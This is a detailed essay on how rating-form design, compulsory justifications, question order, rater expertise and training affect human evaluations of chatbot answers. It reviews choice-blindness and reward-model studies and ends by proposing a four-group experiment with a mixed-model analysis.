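The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could account for some of these changes. Comparing ratings made after arguments for and against an answer is safer, because Palta and colleagues collected both in the same study. On average, people rated the same answers 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after reading an argument in favour than after reading one against.

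Arguments in favour of correct answers seem to have lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible, and become less sure of it. This explanation is reasonable, but the only evidence for the drop is the comparison with the earlier study.

When Palta and colleagues showed arguments in favour of answers to questions about social situations, the ratings of wrong answers rose by almost half a point and those of correct answers fell by a quarter of a point. As in the poster experiment, these opposite changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall average rose by only 0.1 points. A test of whether the arguments changed the distribution of all the ratings together did not detect these changes (p = 0.069).

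Having to write reasons probably changes ratings less than reading GPT-4o's arguments did in the study by Palta and colleagues. Evaluators who write a justification draw on considerations they already have or can find in the answer, and they can mention both merits and faults. Each GPT-4o argument presented the best case for one side, and Palta and colleagues had chosen GPT-4o after a small trial in which people preferred its arguments to those of other models. But evaluators do read persuasive reasons if the form includes a colleague's comments, if an AI system suggests a justification for them to edit, or if the chatbot's answer includes arguments that it is correct. In these cases, ratings may change because of what evaluators read, even if writing has no effect.

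### The missing comparison

None of these four experiments compared numerical ratings of AI outputs with and without a compulsory written justification. They differ from that case in several ways:

| Study | What people judged | Answer | Reasons | Main weakness as evidence about the invented form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Papay and Klinger | Descriptions of events | One of 13 emotions | Wrote a free-text justification | Labels have no order, so ratings might respond differently |
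| McDonnell and colleagues | Web pages | Four verbal points | Copied an excerpt | Many workers may have been careless, and random assignment is unclear |
| Joshi and colleagues | Sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | Highlighted words | Simple task, with low-effort workers removed |
| Palta and colleagues | Answers to everyday questions | 1 to 5 | Read AI-written arguments | Nobody had to write a reason |

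The studies of writing are the most relevant to the invented form, but their results differ. Requiring an excerpt made relevance ratings more accurate, highlighting made little difference to agreement, and a free-text justification had no detectable effect on emotion labels. The most plausible explanation is that asking for reasons helps when people would otherwise be careless, and changes less when they are already trying. If so, a result from one group of evaluators might not hold for another.

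A closer test need not be expensive. Li, Papay and Klinger spent £2,400 on 20 versions of their two tasks, about £120 each. They have already written the offensiveness instructions that ask for a justification. Giving that version to the same number of annotators would probably cost a few hundred pounds at most, even if it took them twice as long. The texts would still be social media comments, but the experiment would show whether having to explain a rating can change it substantially.

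## Do the written reasons show why the rating was given?

Suppose an evaluator using the example form gives a chatbot's travel plan a 2 for helpfulness and writes, "It recommends a museum that has closed." A team can use this comment as information about the plan, an argument for the rating, or a report of what caused the evaluator to choose it.

Each use needs a different check. To test the information, someone can look up whether the museum is still open. To judge the argument, someone has to decide whether one closed museum in an otherwise good plan deserves a 2. To test the causal report, the team would have to replace the museum with an open one and see whether similar evaluators rate the plan higher. A justification can pass the first check and fail the third. The museum may have closed, but the evaluator may have given a 2 mainly because the plan was too long, or because the previous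 one was better.

Developers who want to fix the chatbot mostly need the information in the written reasons. To find out whether its rating form affects scores, a team needs to know what caused them, which is much harder to learn from what people write.

### Reasons that sound plausible

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments. When asked for a reason, they name something that could plausibly have led to the judgment. They are right only when that plausible cause happens to be the real one.

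In the best-known example, recounted in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell, in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely agreed moved towards the position in their essay. But when Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. If something similar happens to evaluators whose opinions shift while they write a justification, a team can't find out by asking them whether the text box changed their ratings.

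Philosophers and psychologists still dispute how far these conclusions go. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A person might know that they compared the stockings and chose one pair without knowing that its position influenced them. Earlier critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. These critics also reanalysed one of Nisbett's later studies and concluded that people did have some access to their reasons. The more recent finding that people often report accurately how they made a choice also counts against the most sweeping version of the claim.

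Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about why they made a judgment when the real influence is noticeable and is also a plausible cause. A dangerous dose in a chatbot's medical advice meets both conditions, so an evaluator who gives it as the reason for a low score is probably right. The effects of the rating form's design usually meet neither. Hardly anyone would write "I gave this a 4 because I gave the last one a 4", or "I avoided the lower numbers because they had minus signs". So a team can't rule out such effects just because no justification mentions them.

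### Defending a choice they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, then secretly swapped some of the chosen faces before asking them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

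One objection is that some of these people may have noticed the swap without saying so. A 2025 study that Wu cites found signs of this in people's behaviour and pupil size. Another objection is that the experiment only shows that people can make up reasons when they see the wrong face, so the reasons they give for their real choices could still be accurate.

Wu adapted the experiment to AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short conversations with an AI assistant and chose the better of two replies to each. They had to justify ten of these choices, each on a separate page that showed only one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of the ten, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

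Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Their justifications for these swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write, so a team could not have picked them out that way. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by what they referred to:

| Justification | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen reply contained |
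| Fits the swapped reply | 42 | 21% | Praises "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped reply contained |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

In one case where the justification fits the swapped reply, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a reply explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people had associated it with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply instead, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply for its "specific and accurate information" about brightness, which can't be why they had preferred the reply about Venus. The justification is also poor information about the output, because the reply they called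 accurate confuses Lucifer with the planet.

The table makes people's reasons look more trustworthy than the 91% figure does. In 111 of the unreported swaps, the justification was specific enough to trace, and 62% of these justifications fit the reply the person had really chosen. These people seem to have written from memory, without reading the page closely. Their reasons were about the right text, though they may not have caused the choice. In only about a fifth of all the swaps did people give specific reasons for the reply they had not chosen.

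Even this fifth is uncertain. Language models sorted the justifications, and although Wu checked the results by hand, a second review moved 13 of them to a different category. The sorting also covered only justifications for swaps. A useful baseline would be the share of justifications for real choices that also seem to fit the rejected reply, as might happen when both replies list steps but one does it better.

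### How far the swap experiment reaches

The sample is small, but the main result doesn't depend on a few unusual people. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that went unreported. This treats the 200 swaps as independent, which isn't quite right, because all 18 reports came from 11 people. A rough calculation that allows for this gives an only slightly wider interval, about 85% to 96%.

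A bigger question is how many people noticed a swap and said nothing. Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have worked it out only when prompted by the questionnaire, but others may have taken the swap for a software error and carried on. Wu argues that this makes no difference in practice, since a company would receive the same data either way. But it matters for interpreting the reasons, because someone who notices the wrong reply and describes it anyway to get the job done isn't mistaken about why they made their choice.

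The task also made swaps easy to miss. Participants couldn't see the two replies side by side when they wrote, and the page didn't show whether they had chosen reply A or B. Many preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. People can easily find something good to say about either of two similar replies. They might be much better at noticing a swap between a helpful reply and a useless one.

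The software recorded each choice before it showed the swapped reply, so the experiment does not show that 91% of the choices, or any of them, were wrong. Wu also trained models on deliberately corrupted labels and found that moderate corruption barely changed the results of ordinary accuracy tests, but the swap experiment does not estimate how many real labels are corrupt.

On the invented form, the evaluator rates one answer at a time with the answer still on the screen, so another answer can't be swapped in unnoticed. The closest equivalent would be to change an evaluator's 2 to a 4 and ask them to explain the 4. They might accept the change because a number is easy to forget, or they might judge the answer again and object. We can't tell which from Wu's results, because they concern choices rather than ratings. But the results suggest that a form with the text box on a separate page should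 show the evaluator both the answer and the rating again.

### Useful even if they are not causes

A written reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the rating. If a rater correctly points out that a museum in a travel plan has closed, developers can fix the plan whether or not the closure is why the rater gave it a 2. AI developers have tested how useful written reasons are by training scoring models on them. These models predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer.

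Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected reasons for *HelpSteer2-Preference* with a form similar to the invented one. Annotators read two answers to the same request and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in their own words. Most tasks had three to five annotators each, and the justifications averaged about four sentences.

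A language model classified what the justifications discussed. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of them and correctness in 61.4%, but style, such as friendliness or humour, in only 5.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. It could equally mean that annotators had learned what counts as a good reason, since the guidelines told them to put following instructions and correctness first. A friendly tone or an answer's position could have influenced a choice without appearing in the text. If position contributed to the annotators' slight preference for the second answer, they were probably as unaware of its influence as the people who chose stockings.

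Wang and colleagues then trained a large language model to write a justification like the annotators' and name the better answer. They trained another version to name only the better answer. They compared the two on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two answers. The overall score is the average of four categories:

| RewardBench category | Full justification | Choice only |
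|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 90.0 |

Training the model to write justifications made it slightly worse overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer why people prefer an answer, and that this works better than copying their explanations. But more than three quarters of the gap comes from mathematics and code, while the training data came from general conversations. The justifications helped with difficult chat, which Wang and colleagues consider the category closest to what their data was meant to teach.

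The 1.9-point gap is also uncertain, because the researchers tried several training settings for each version and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. Luck and tuning could account for some of the difference. The researchers warn that a dataset with a different size, subject or style of justification could give a different result.

The comparison also can't show whether writing reasons improved the annotators' choices. Both versions learned from choices by people who had to justify them, so any benefit or harm to the choices would affect both scores. The comparison doesn't show that the reasons were false either, because a true explanation can be hard for a model to learn from if the model has to reproduce all of the text, including vague praise and varied wording.

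Some of the same researchers later released a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with more than 40,000 comparisons, including many about science, programming and languages other than English. They asked for justifications of only 10 to 50 words. They also stopped using RewardBench, partly because the best models already scored above 95%. Another problem was that the right and wrong answers in some mathematics tasks had different layouts, so a model could pick the right one without checking the mathematics. These tasks belong to the reasoning category, which is a further reason to give little weight to the gap between 88.1 and 90.0.

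### Checking the points instead of copying the words

Two teams at Alibaba got better results by using the HelpSteer3 justifications differently. They trained models to write reasons before choosing an answer. They rewarded a model for the right choice, and rewarded it more if its reasons made the same main points as the human justification, even in different words.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared this with training that rewarded only the right choice. The extra reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found larger gains. Their smaller model's average on two benchmarks rose from 76.8 to 82.9, and their larger model's from 80.3 to 84.6. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model's choices stopped following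 from its reasons.

In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer for different reasons. A user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for something called "Tips", telling people to play their game in advance. The expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. The explanation from o3-mini listed two strengths of B: its emoji and its heading, which said the adverts were under 100 characters. It included none of the expert's four points, while the explanation from the larger model o3 included three.

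If training rewards only the choice, o3-mini gets full reward here for trusting a heading, and will get the next case wrong if the heading is false. The expert's justification gives the model two things to check, the length and the missing name, even if they weren't what swayed the expert. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that an AI judge can reach the right verdict with an unsound justification, but its method assesses the reasons without comparing them to a human explanation.

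Human reasons for some comparisons can also help with others that nobody explained. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 comparisons with human justifications to train a helper model to write a checklist of points that a good justification should cover. The helper then wrote checklists for another 48,000 comparisons that recorded only the choice. They report improvements on seven benchmarks.

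These studies don't contradict the 2024 result, because the models, data and tests were different. The contrast suggests that justifications are more useful as a list of points to check than as text to imitate. A team that reads justifications itself can use them the same way, by recording and checking each specific claim about the chatbot's answer. More than a third of the justifications for Wu's swaps were like "Good response. I like it", which contains nothing to check.

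Even the best models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* matched only about 40% of the human reasons. But a justification that misses some of those reasons isn't always wrong, because people can prefer the same answer for different, equally good reasons. How bad the 40% figure is depends on how often two people would give the same reasons.

### When the number and the words disagree

A mismatch between a rating and its justification can reveal a problem that neither would show alone. The HelpSteer2 form had no option for "equally good", because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Some annotators therefore picked a winner but wrote that the answers were equal. Their recorded choice looks like a weak preference, but the text shows that they may have had none. Wang and colleagues excluded the 7.6% of justifications that named no winner from their training set,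 which made the text easier for software to process. A team that wants to improve its form should read such justifications before discarding them.

Here are some invented examples for ratings from 1 to 5:

| Chatbot's answer | Rating | Justification | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to clean a sink | 5 | "Clear steps, but it says to mix bleach and vinegar" | The evaluator thinks helpfulness means clarity, noticed the danger only while writing, or doesn't know that the mixture gives off toxic gas |
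| Reply to a grieving friend | 2 | "Polite and well written" | The evaluator dislikes something they can't name, or clicked the wrong number |
| History of a bridge, without sources | 4 | "Good use of sources" | The evaluator is thinking of another answer, or reused an old justification |

Comparing evaluators helps narrow down the explanation. If several people mention the bleach and still give the answer a 5, the form probably needs to define helpfulness as including safety. If only one person does, that person more likely made a slip or didn't know something relevant. The justification about sources matches its rating but not the answer, so a team that compares only the rating with the justification would miss the error.

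Changing every rating to fit its written reason would be a mistake. The reply to the grieving friend may deserve its 2 despite the praise written beside it, and removing such ratings would favour chatbots whose faults are hard to describe. In the bleach example, the written reason is the better guide, because anyone can check that the advice is dangerous.

To find mismatches among thousands of ratings, a team could have someone guess each rating from the justification alone, then look at the cases where the guess and the actual rating differ most. A close guess isn't strong evidence that the written reasons are the real ones, because people may choose their words to fit the number they have just given.

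The team could then return the doubtful cases to the evaluators, showing each answer without the old rating or justification and asking for a new rating. This would be safer than asking "Why did you give this a 5?", which may only prompt them to defend the 5, as many of Wu's participants defended replies they had rejected. If the evaluator now gives a 1, the 5 was probably a slip or a hasty judgment. If they give another 5, the team can ask what they think "helpful" means.

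## Which evaluators should be most affected?

Few participants in these experiments scored AI outputs, so the effects to expect in evaluators depend partly on how their work differs from answering a survey. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare surveys with labelling, in which they include giving feedback on AI outputs. Survey respondents answer many different questions, usually about themselves, and stop when the questions run out. Labellers mostly judge things other than themselves. They answer the same question about one item after another and often decide when to stop. Evaluators are also usually paid, some are trained, and they can check some of what they score.

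### The same question about a text on the screen

Question order should affect evaluators less than it affects survey respondents, because evaluators can reread a chatbot's answer instead of relying on memory. But the numerals on a scale probably still affect evaluators, even though they aren't rating themselves, since signed numerals also raised ratings of politicians and of students' parents.

However, Eckman and colleagues point out that feedback on AI outputs often asks for opinions, such as which reply is most relevant. Context influences answers to opinion questions especially easily, because people often form an opinion only when asked. Question order changed answers even about abortion, which most people had thought about before, so it could well affect evaluators' opinions of a chatbot's answer they have just read.

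Repetition probably strengthens some effects and weakens others. It allows carry-over from one item to the next, and it teaches evaluators which scores lead to extra work, which is how motivated misreporting starts. But people also learn to use the scale. The reliable translation workers were influenced less by their previous score as they went on. An evaluator who has scored forty answers may also compare the next one with those and pay less attention to whether the scale starts at 0 or −5, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

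Pay could increase or reduce these effects. A fixed fee per item rewards speed, and careless work seems to increase carry-over, as among the translation workers who failed quality checks. But many projects accept only workers who pass a quiz or do well on test items with known answers. This should reduce the effects, but only for questions that have known answers, such as whether a chatbot's answer contains a false date that the team planted. Warmth is harder to test because a team can't easily write a reply that deserves exactly a 4.

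Written definitions help only if people read them. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents rarely open definitions hidden behind links, especially when they think they already understand the word. The form used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had extra information of this kind for three of its questions. Evaluators may skip a definition of "helpful" because nearly everyone thinks they know what it means.

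### Do strong opinions protect people?

Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, used 27 split-ballot experiments in American telephone surveys to test the intuitive idea that someone with a firm opinion will report it however the question is asked. After answering their version of a question, people said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were.

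Five of the experiments varied question order. Four used the abortion questions, and the fifth asked whether Japan and the United States should be free to restrict imports from each other. The table shows how much question order changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Experiment | People certain of their opinion | People less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, August 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Abortion, January 1981 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
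| Abortion, October 1981 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Abortion, July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Imports, March 1983 | 30.7 | 22.7 |

In the first of five experiments on certainty, people who were more certain of their opinions seemed well protected from these effects, but there was no significant difference in the other four. Across all 27 experiments, which also varied wording and answer options, the effects were on average about as large for strong opinions as for weak ones.

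The exception was the effect of offering a middle option. Interviewers asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, and offered some people the option "about the same as they are now". Offering it raised the share who chose it by 9.5 percentage points among people who felt strongly and by 23.2 among the rest. Two similar experiments found gaps at least as large. People with strong feelings tend to have more extreme opinions, so a middle option appeals to them less.

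Evaluators often disagree about whether one output is better than another. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems and could call them equal. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas about 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, presumably one person called the ideas equal and the other preferred one. If Krosnick and Schuman's exception applies here, removing the "equal" option would mostly change the answers of people with slight preferences.

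One weakness of the 1988 experiments is that people reported the strength of their opinion just after the question whose wording or order varied, so the question could have influenced that report too. Krosnick and Schuman found little sign of this. Lavine, Huff and colleagues later measured strength in several ways three weeks before their experiment (*The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, 1998). Bassili and Krosnick looked at how fast people answered and how extreme their opinions were (*Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, 2000). The 1988 results don't settle the question for strong opinions in general, but they are still a good reason not to rely on evaluators who merely say they are sure.

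Krosnick and Schuman suspect that each effect has its own causes, so different people are susceptible to each. If so, a team can't expect to find one type of evaluator who is resistant to all of them.

### Knowledge helps with some effects

Knowledge of a subject seems to protect people from the kind of change that Wilson and Schooler found when students explained their taste in jam. In a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, explaining an attitude changed it mostly among people who knew little about the subject. This is probably because people who know a subject well have already noticed most of its good and bad points, so the reasons they think of fit their existing opinion, whereas a novice may think of two or three points that happen to lean one way.

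Expertise did not similarly reduce order effects in professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), philosophers and two comparison groups judged moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order affected all the groups about equally. It even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario, but this didn't reduce the effects. According to a draft of the same study, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, people who claimed expertise on the issues, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

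These findings are compatible if the effects have different causes. It may also matter that philosophers never find out whether their verdict on a dilemma was right. An experienced editor who scores a chatbot's poems probably never finds out whether the scores were right either.

### Training people to use the same standard

Frame-of-reference training, developed for people who judge employees, teaches raters a shared standard. A trainer explains each quality and describes good and bad performance, the raters score a practice case, and the trainer tells them the correct score and the reasons for it. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and found that the training makes ratings more accurate, though some kinds of accuracy improve more than others.

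*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies with 471 students, who watched videos of a weak manager and a strong one and rated both from 1 to 5. Randomly chosen students first had about 45 minutes of this training, while the others heard the definitions and watched a general video about assessing performance.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings due to the difference between the managers | 54.6% | 33.5% |
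| Average overall rating of the weak manager | 2.67 | 2.94 |
| Average overall rating of the strong manager | 3.86 | 3.93 |

Training mainly affected ratings of the weak manager, perhaps because untrained people are reluctant to give low scores or don't recognise poor work. But there were only two videos, so something else about that manager could be responsible. The trained students' averages were also only slightly closer to the experts'. For the weak manager, they differed from the experts' by an average of 0.21 points across five qualities, compared with 0.30 for the untrained students.

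In *Rater training* (2017), practice ratings improved accuracy, especially with feedback, while explaining the standard raised agreement but not accuracy. Someone who scores hundreds of chatbot answers gets plenty of practice, but may never get feedback on which scores were wrong.

Studies in medicine have found mixed effects of training on raters' accuracy. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to online training or to studying the rubric alone, and the trained group agreed better with the correct scores. But the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026) includes a study of 21 physicians in which a 90-minute workshop made raters stricter without making them measurably more accurate. If a team trains its evaluators after testing one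 chatbot and before testing another, added strictness could make the second chatbot look worse.

None of these studies tested whether training reduces the effects of numerals, order or justifications. Training should reduce any effect that arises because people are unsure what a score means. If everyone has seen an example of a 2, they have less need to infer its meaning from a minus sign. Carry-over may be harder to remove. *Guidelines* (2017), a set of recommendations for supervisors who observe medical trainees, warns that recent experiences and first impressions often influence supervisors' criteria. It adds that training helps but doesn't eliminate the limitations of their judgments.

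### The same choice three days later

A judgment that changes on its own within days could easily be influenced by a rating form. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether judgments change this way, using people's own questions to ChatGPT. Participants compared two new replies to each question, one of which drew on personal information about them. They chose from five options between "A much better" and "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle, and could add a note. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

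| First choice | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

A change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so people who answered at random the second time would have matched their first answers less than 50% of the time. If about 18% of those random answers were ties, the same share as in the main study, the match rate would have been about 41%. People did better than that overall, but they were far from consistent, even though they were judging replies to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

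These figures are rough because they come from ten people. If we treat all 75 choices as independent, the 95% interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 75%, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Because people made several choices each, the true interval and margin of error are probably wider.

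The retest used the same form both times, so it shows how unstable choices can be but not how much a form changes them. People who choose consistently may still be affected by the form, because their habits in using it can be consistent too.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of AI replies were, on a five-point scale with a written description of every point. When they rated some pairs again, they gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question, and never changed a score by more than one point. Yet they often disagreed with each other, more about the replies' meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than about their form, such as layout and sentence structure (0.61). Meaning takes more judgment because people have to decide for themselves whether two pieces of advice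 amount to the same thing, whereas they can see whether both replies use lists.

Agreement can be much higher or lower on other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored AI responses, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people judged how well AI responses interpreted what someone had said, including whether they kept its nuances, and the reliability of a single rater was 0.49 to 0.55. When people agree almost perfectly, the form can't be affecting them very differently, but it could still shift everyone's scores together.

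### A warm reply and a proof

Suppose a novice rates the warmth of a chatbot's reply to someone who has lost their job, while a mathematician scores a chatbot's proof. The mathematician's rubric gives 4 for a complete proof, 3 for a small gap, 2 for the right idea with a serious gap, and 1 for anything worse. The novice has a scale from 1 to 5 labelled "warmth", with no description of what each score means.

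If something on the form raised both the novice's and the mathematician's judgments by 0.2 points, more of the novice's ratings would change. The novice's opinions can fall anywhere between two scores, so about 20% of the novice's ratings would go up by a point (ignoring replies already at the top). Suppose nine in ten proofs clearly fit one of the mathematician's descriptions, and the rest could fall anywhere between two. Then only about 2% of the mathematician's ratings would change.

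The judgments themselves should also shift by different amounts:

| Feature of the form | Novice rating warmth | Mathematician scoring a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Signed numerals | Could matter a lot, because a negative number may suggest that the reply was hurtful | Should matter little, because every score has a description |
| A very bad item just before | Could push the rating up or down | Should matter little for whether a step is valid, but more for whether a gap is "serious" |
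| Reasons before the score | May give too much weight to things that are easy to name, such as an apology | May improve the score if writing exposes a gap |
| Reasons only for low scores | Probably fewer low scores, because coldness is hard to explain | Could also mean fewer low scores, if describing the error takes a long time |

These are predictions, and the mathematician may be less protected than the table suggests. The philosophers were experts too, and a tired mathematician can ignore the rubric and give a proof a 4 without checking every step.

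The form can also affect some of a person's answers more than others. If the mathematician must next rate how pleasant the proof was to read, there may be no rubric and no fact to check, and the rating could depend on the form almost as much as the novice's rating of warmth does.

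## How can a team test its own form and choose a better one?

A team can run the experiment that the research lacks on its own evaluators. Suppose it has an old chatbot and a new one, and both have answered the same 100 requests. It randomly assigns each evaluator to one of four versions of the invented form:

| Group | What the evaluator does for each answer |
|---|---|
| Rating only | Rates it from 1 to 5 |
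| Rating first | Rates it, then writes a justification |
| Reason first | Writes what they think of it, then sees the scale and rates it |
| Random requests | Rates it, with a one in ten chance of then having to justify the rating |

Comparing the first two groups shows how requiring a justification affects ratings. The second and third groups differ only in whether raters score or justify first. Raters in the fourth group are asked to explain randomly chosen scores, so comparing it with the first mainly shows how knowing they might have to explain a score affects people's ratings.

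Each evaluator rates 20 answers, ten from each chatbot, in their own random order and without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. Nobody sees both answers to the same request, because they would judge the second against the first. The team assigns people to a version of the form only after they agree to take part, so nobody can pick the one with less writing. It should also pay by the hour, as Kern and colleagues did, so that people who have to write don't earn less for their time.

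All four groups need the same rule about changing a rating. The most informative rule lets evaluators change it until they go on to the next answer, while the software stores both the first and final ratings. The first ratings show the effects of expecting to write and of having written about earlier answers. The changes show how people revise their ratings when they go back. In the reason-first group, the text should lock before the scale appears, or people could rewrite their reasons to fit the rating. If the team's real form locks ratings at once, the experiment should too.

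The software should also log the time on each screen and the point where anyone quits. Eckman and colleagues recommend keeping such records because they help identify careless work, but warn that collecting them raises privacy concerns. Differences in drop-out can also shift a group's average, so the team should check whether those who left had been giving lower ratings than those who stayed.

Having each person use only one of the four versions takes more people than having everyone use all four in turn, but it prevents one version from affecting ratings on the next. People who have just justified 20 ratings may keep looking for reasons after the text box disappears. Suppose writing justifications lowers ratings by 0.2 points, and half of this effect remains when people switch to the form without the box. Those who start without the box will show the full difference of 0.2, while those who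 start with it will show only 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives 0.15, which underestimates the effect.

### A model that separates the effects

For two of the groups, such as rating only and rating first, the team can analyse the ratings with this model:

$$Y_{pa} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_a + \beta_2 F_p + \beta_3 S_a F_p + u_p + v_a + e_{pa}$$

$Y_{pa}$ is person *p*'s rating of answer *a*. $S_a$ is −½ if the old chatbot wrote the answer and ½ if the new one did. $F_p$ is −½ if the person's form has no text box and ½ if it has one. The last three terms are the person's leniency, how much better or worse the answer is than its chatbot's average, and everything else. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed effects (the βs) with random effects (*u* and *v*), which treat these people and answers as samples from many possible ones.

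Suppose the average ratings are 3.50 for the old chatbot and 3.70 for the new one without the text box, and 3.40 and 3.45 with it. The coefficients are then:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average of the four means | 3.51 |
| β₁ | The new chatbot's lead, averaged over the two forms | 0.125 |
| β₂ | Effect of the text box, averaged over the two chatbots | −0.175 |
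| β₃ | Change in the new chatbot's lead when the form has a text box | −0.15 |

β₂ is the uniform effect, which matters only when a team compares scores from different forms. β₃ is the interaction, which threatens even a comparison on a single form. Here it shrinks the new chatbot's lead from 0.20 to 0.05.

The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the meaning of the other coefficients depends on how the team codes the variables. If the team used 0 and 1 instead of −½ and ½, β₁ would be the lead on the form without the box (0.20), and β₂ would be the effect on the old chatbot alone (−0.10). β₃ is −0.15 either way. To analyse all four groups at once, the team adds a form variable and an interaction for each of the other two groups.

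*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) analyses human ratings with a fuller model, in which people and items can differ both in their average ratings and in how much the choice of system changes those ratings. In the four-group experiment, such a model can allow for some evaluators liking the new chatbot more than others do, and for the text box affecting some answers more than others. It can't estimate how much the text box affects each evaluator, because each evaluator uses only one form.

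The model also can't distinguish a good answer from one that every evaluator has misjudged in the same way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by a difficult item, by an annotator's lasting habits and by passing circumstances such as tiredness. If a false but plausible date fools all the evaluators, the model will attribute the resulting scores to the answer's quality.

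For the same reason, a difference between two forms doesn't show which form is better. To find out, the team can add pairs of answers that are identical except for a planted error, and give each evaluator one version from each pair. In the analysis, the correct and flawed versions replace the two chatbots. If evaluators mark the flawed versions down by 0.3 points without a text box and by 0.6 with one, β₃ is 0.3 in favour of the box. The team should also check how much the ratings vary on each form, because a form that spreads out all the ratings would also widen the gap between correct and flawed versions.

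Some interactions come from the scale itself, as when one chatbot's ratings are already near the top. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that an interaction smaller than both main effects may only reflect how raters turn their judgments into responses. The reported lead has still changed, but the team would need to add finer distinctions at the top of the scale, and removing the text box would not help.

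### How many ratings does the experiment need?

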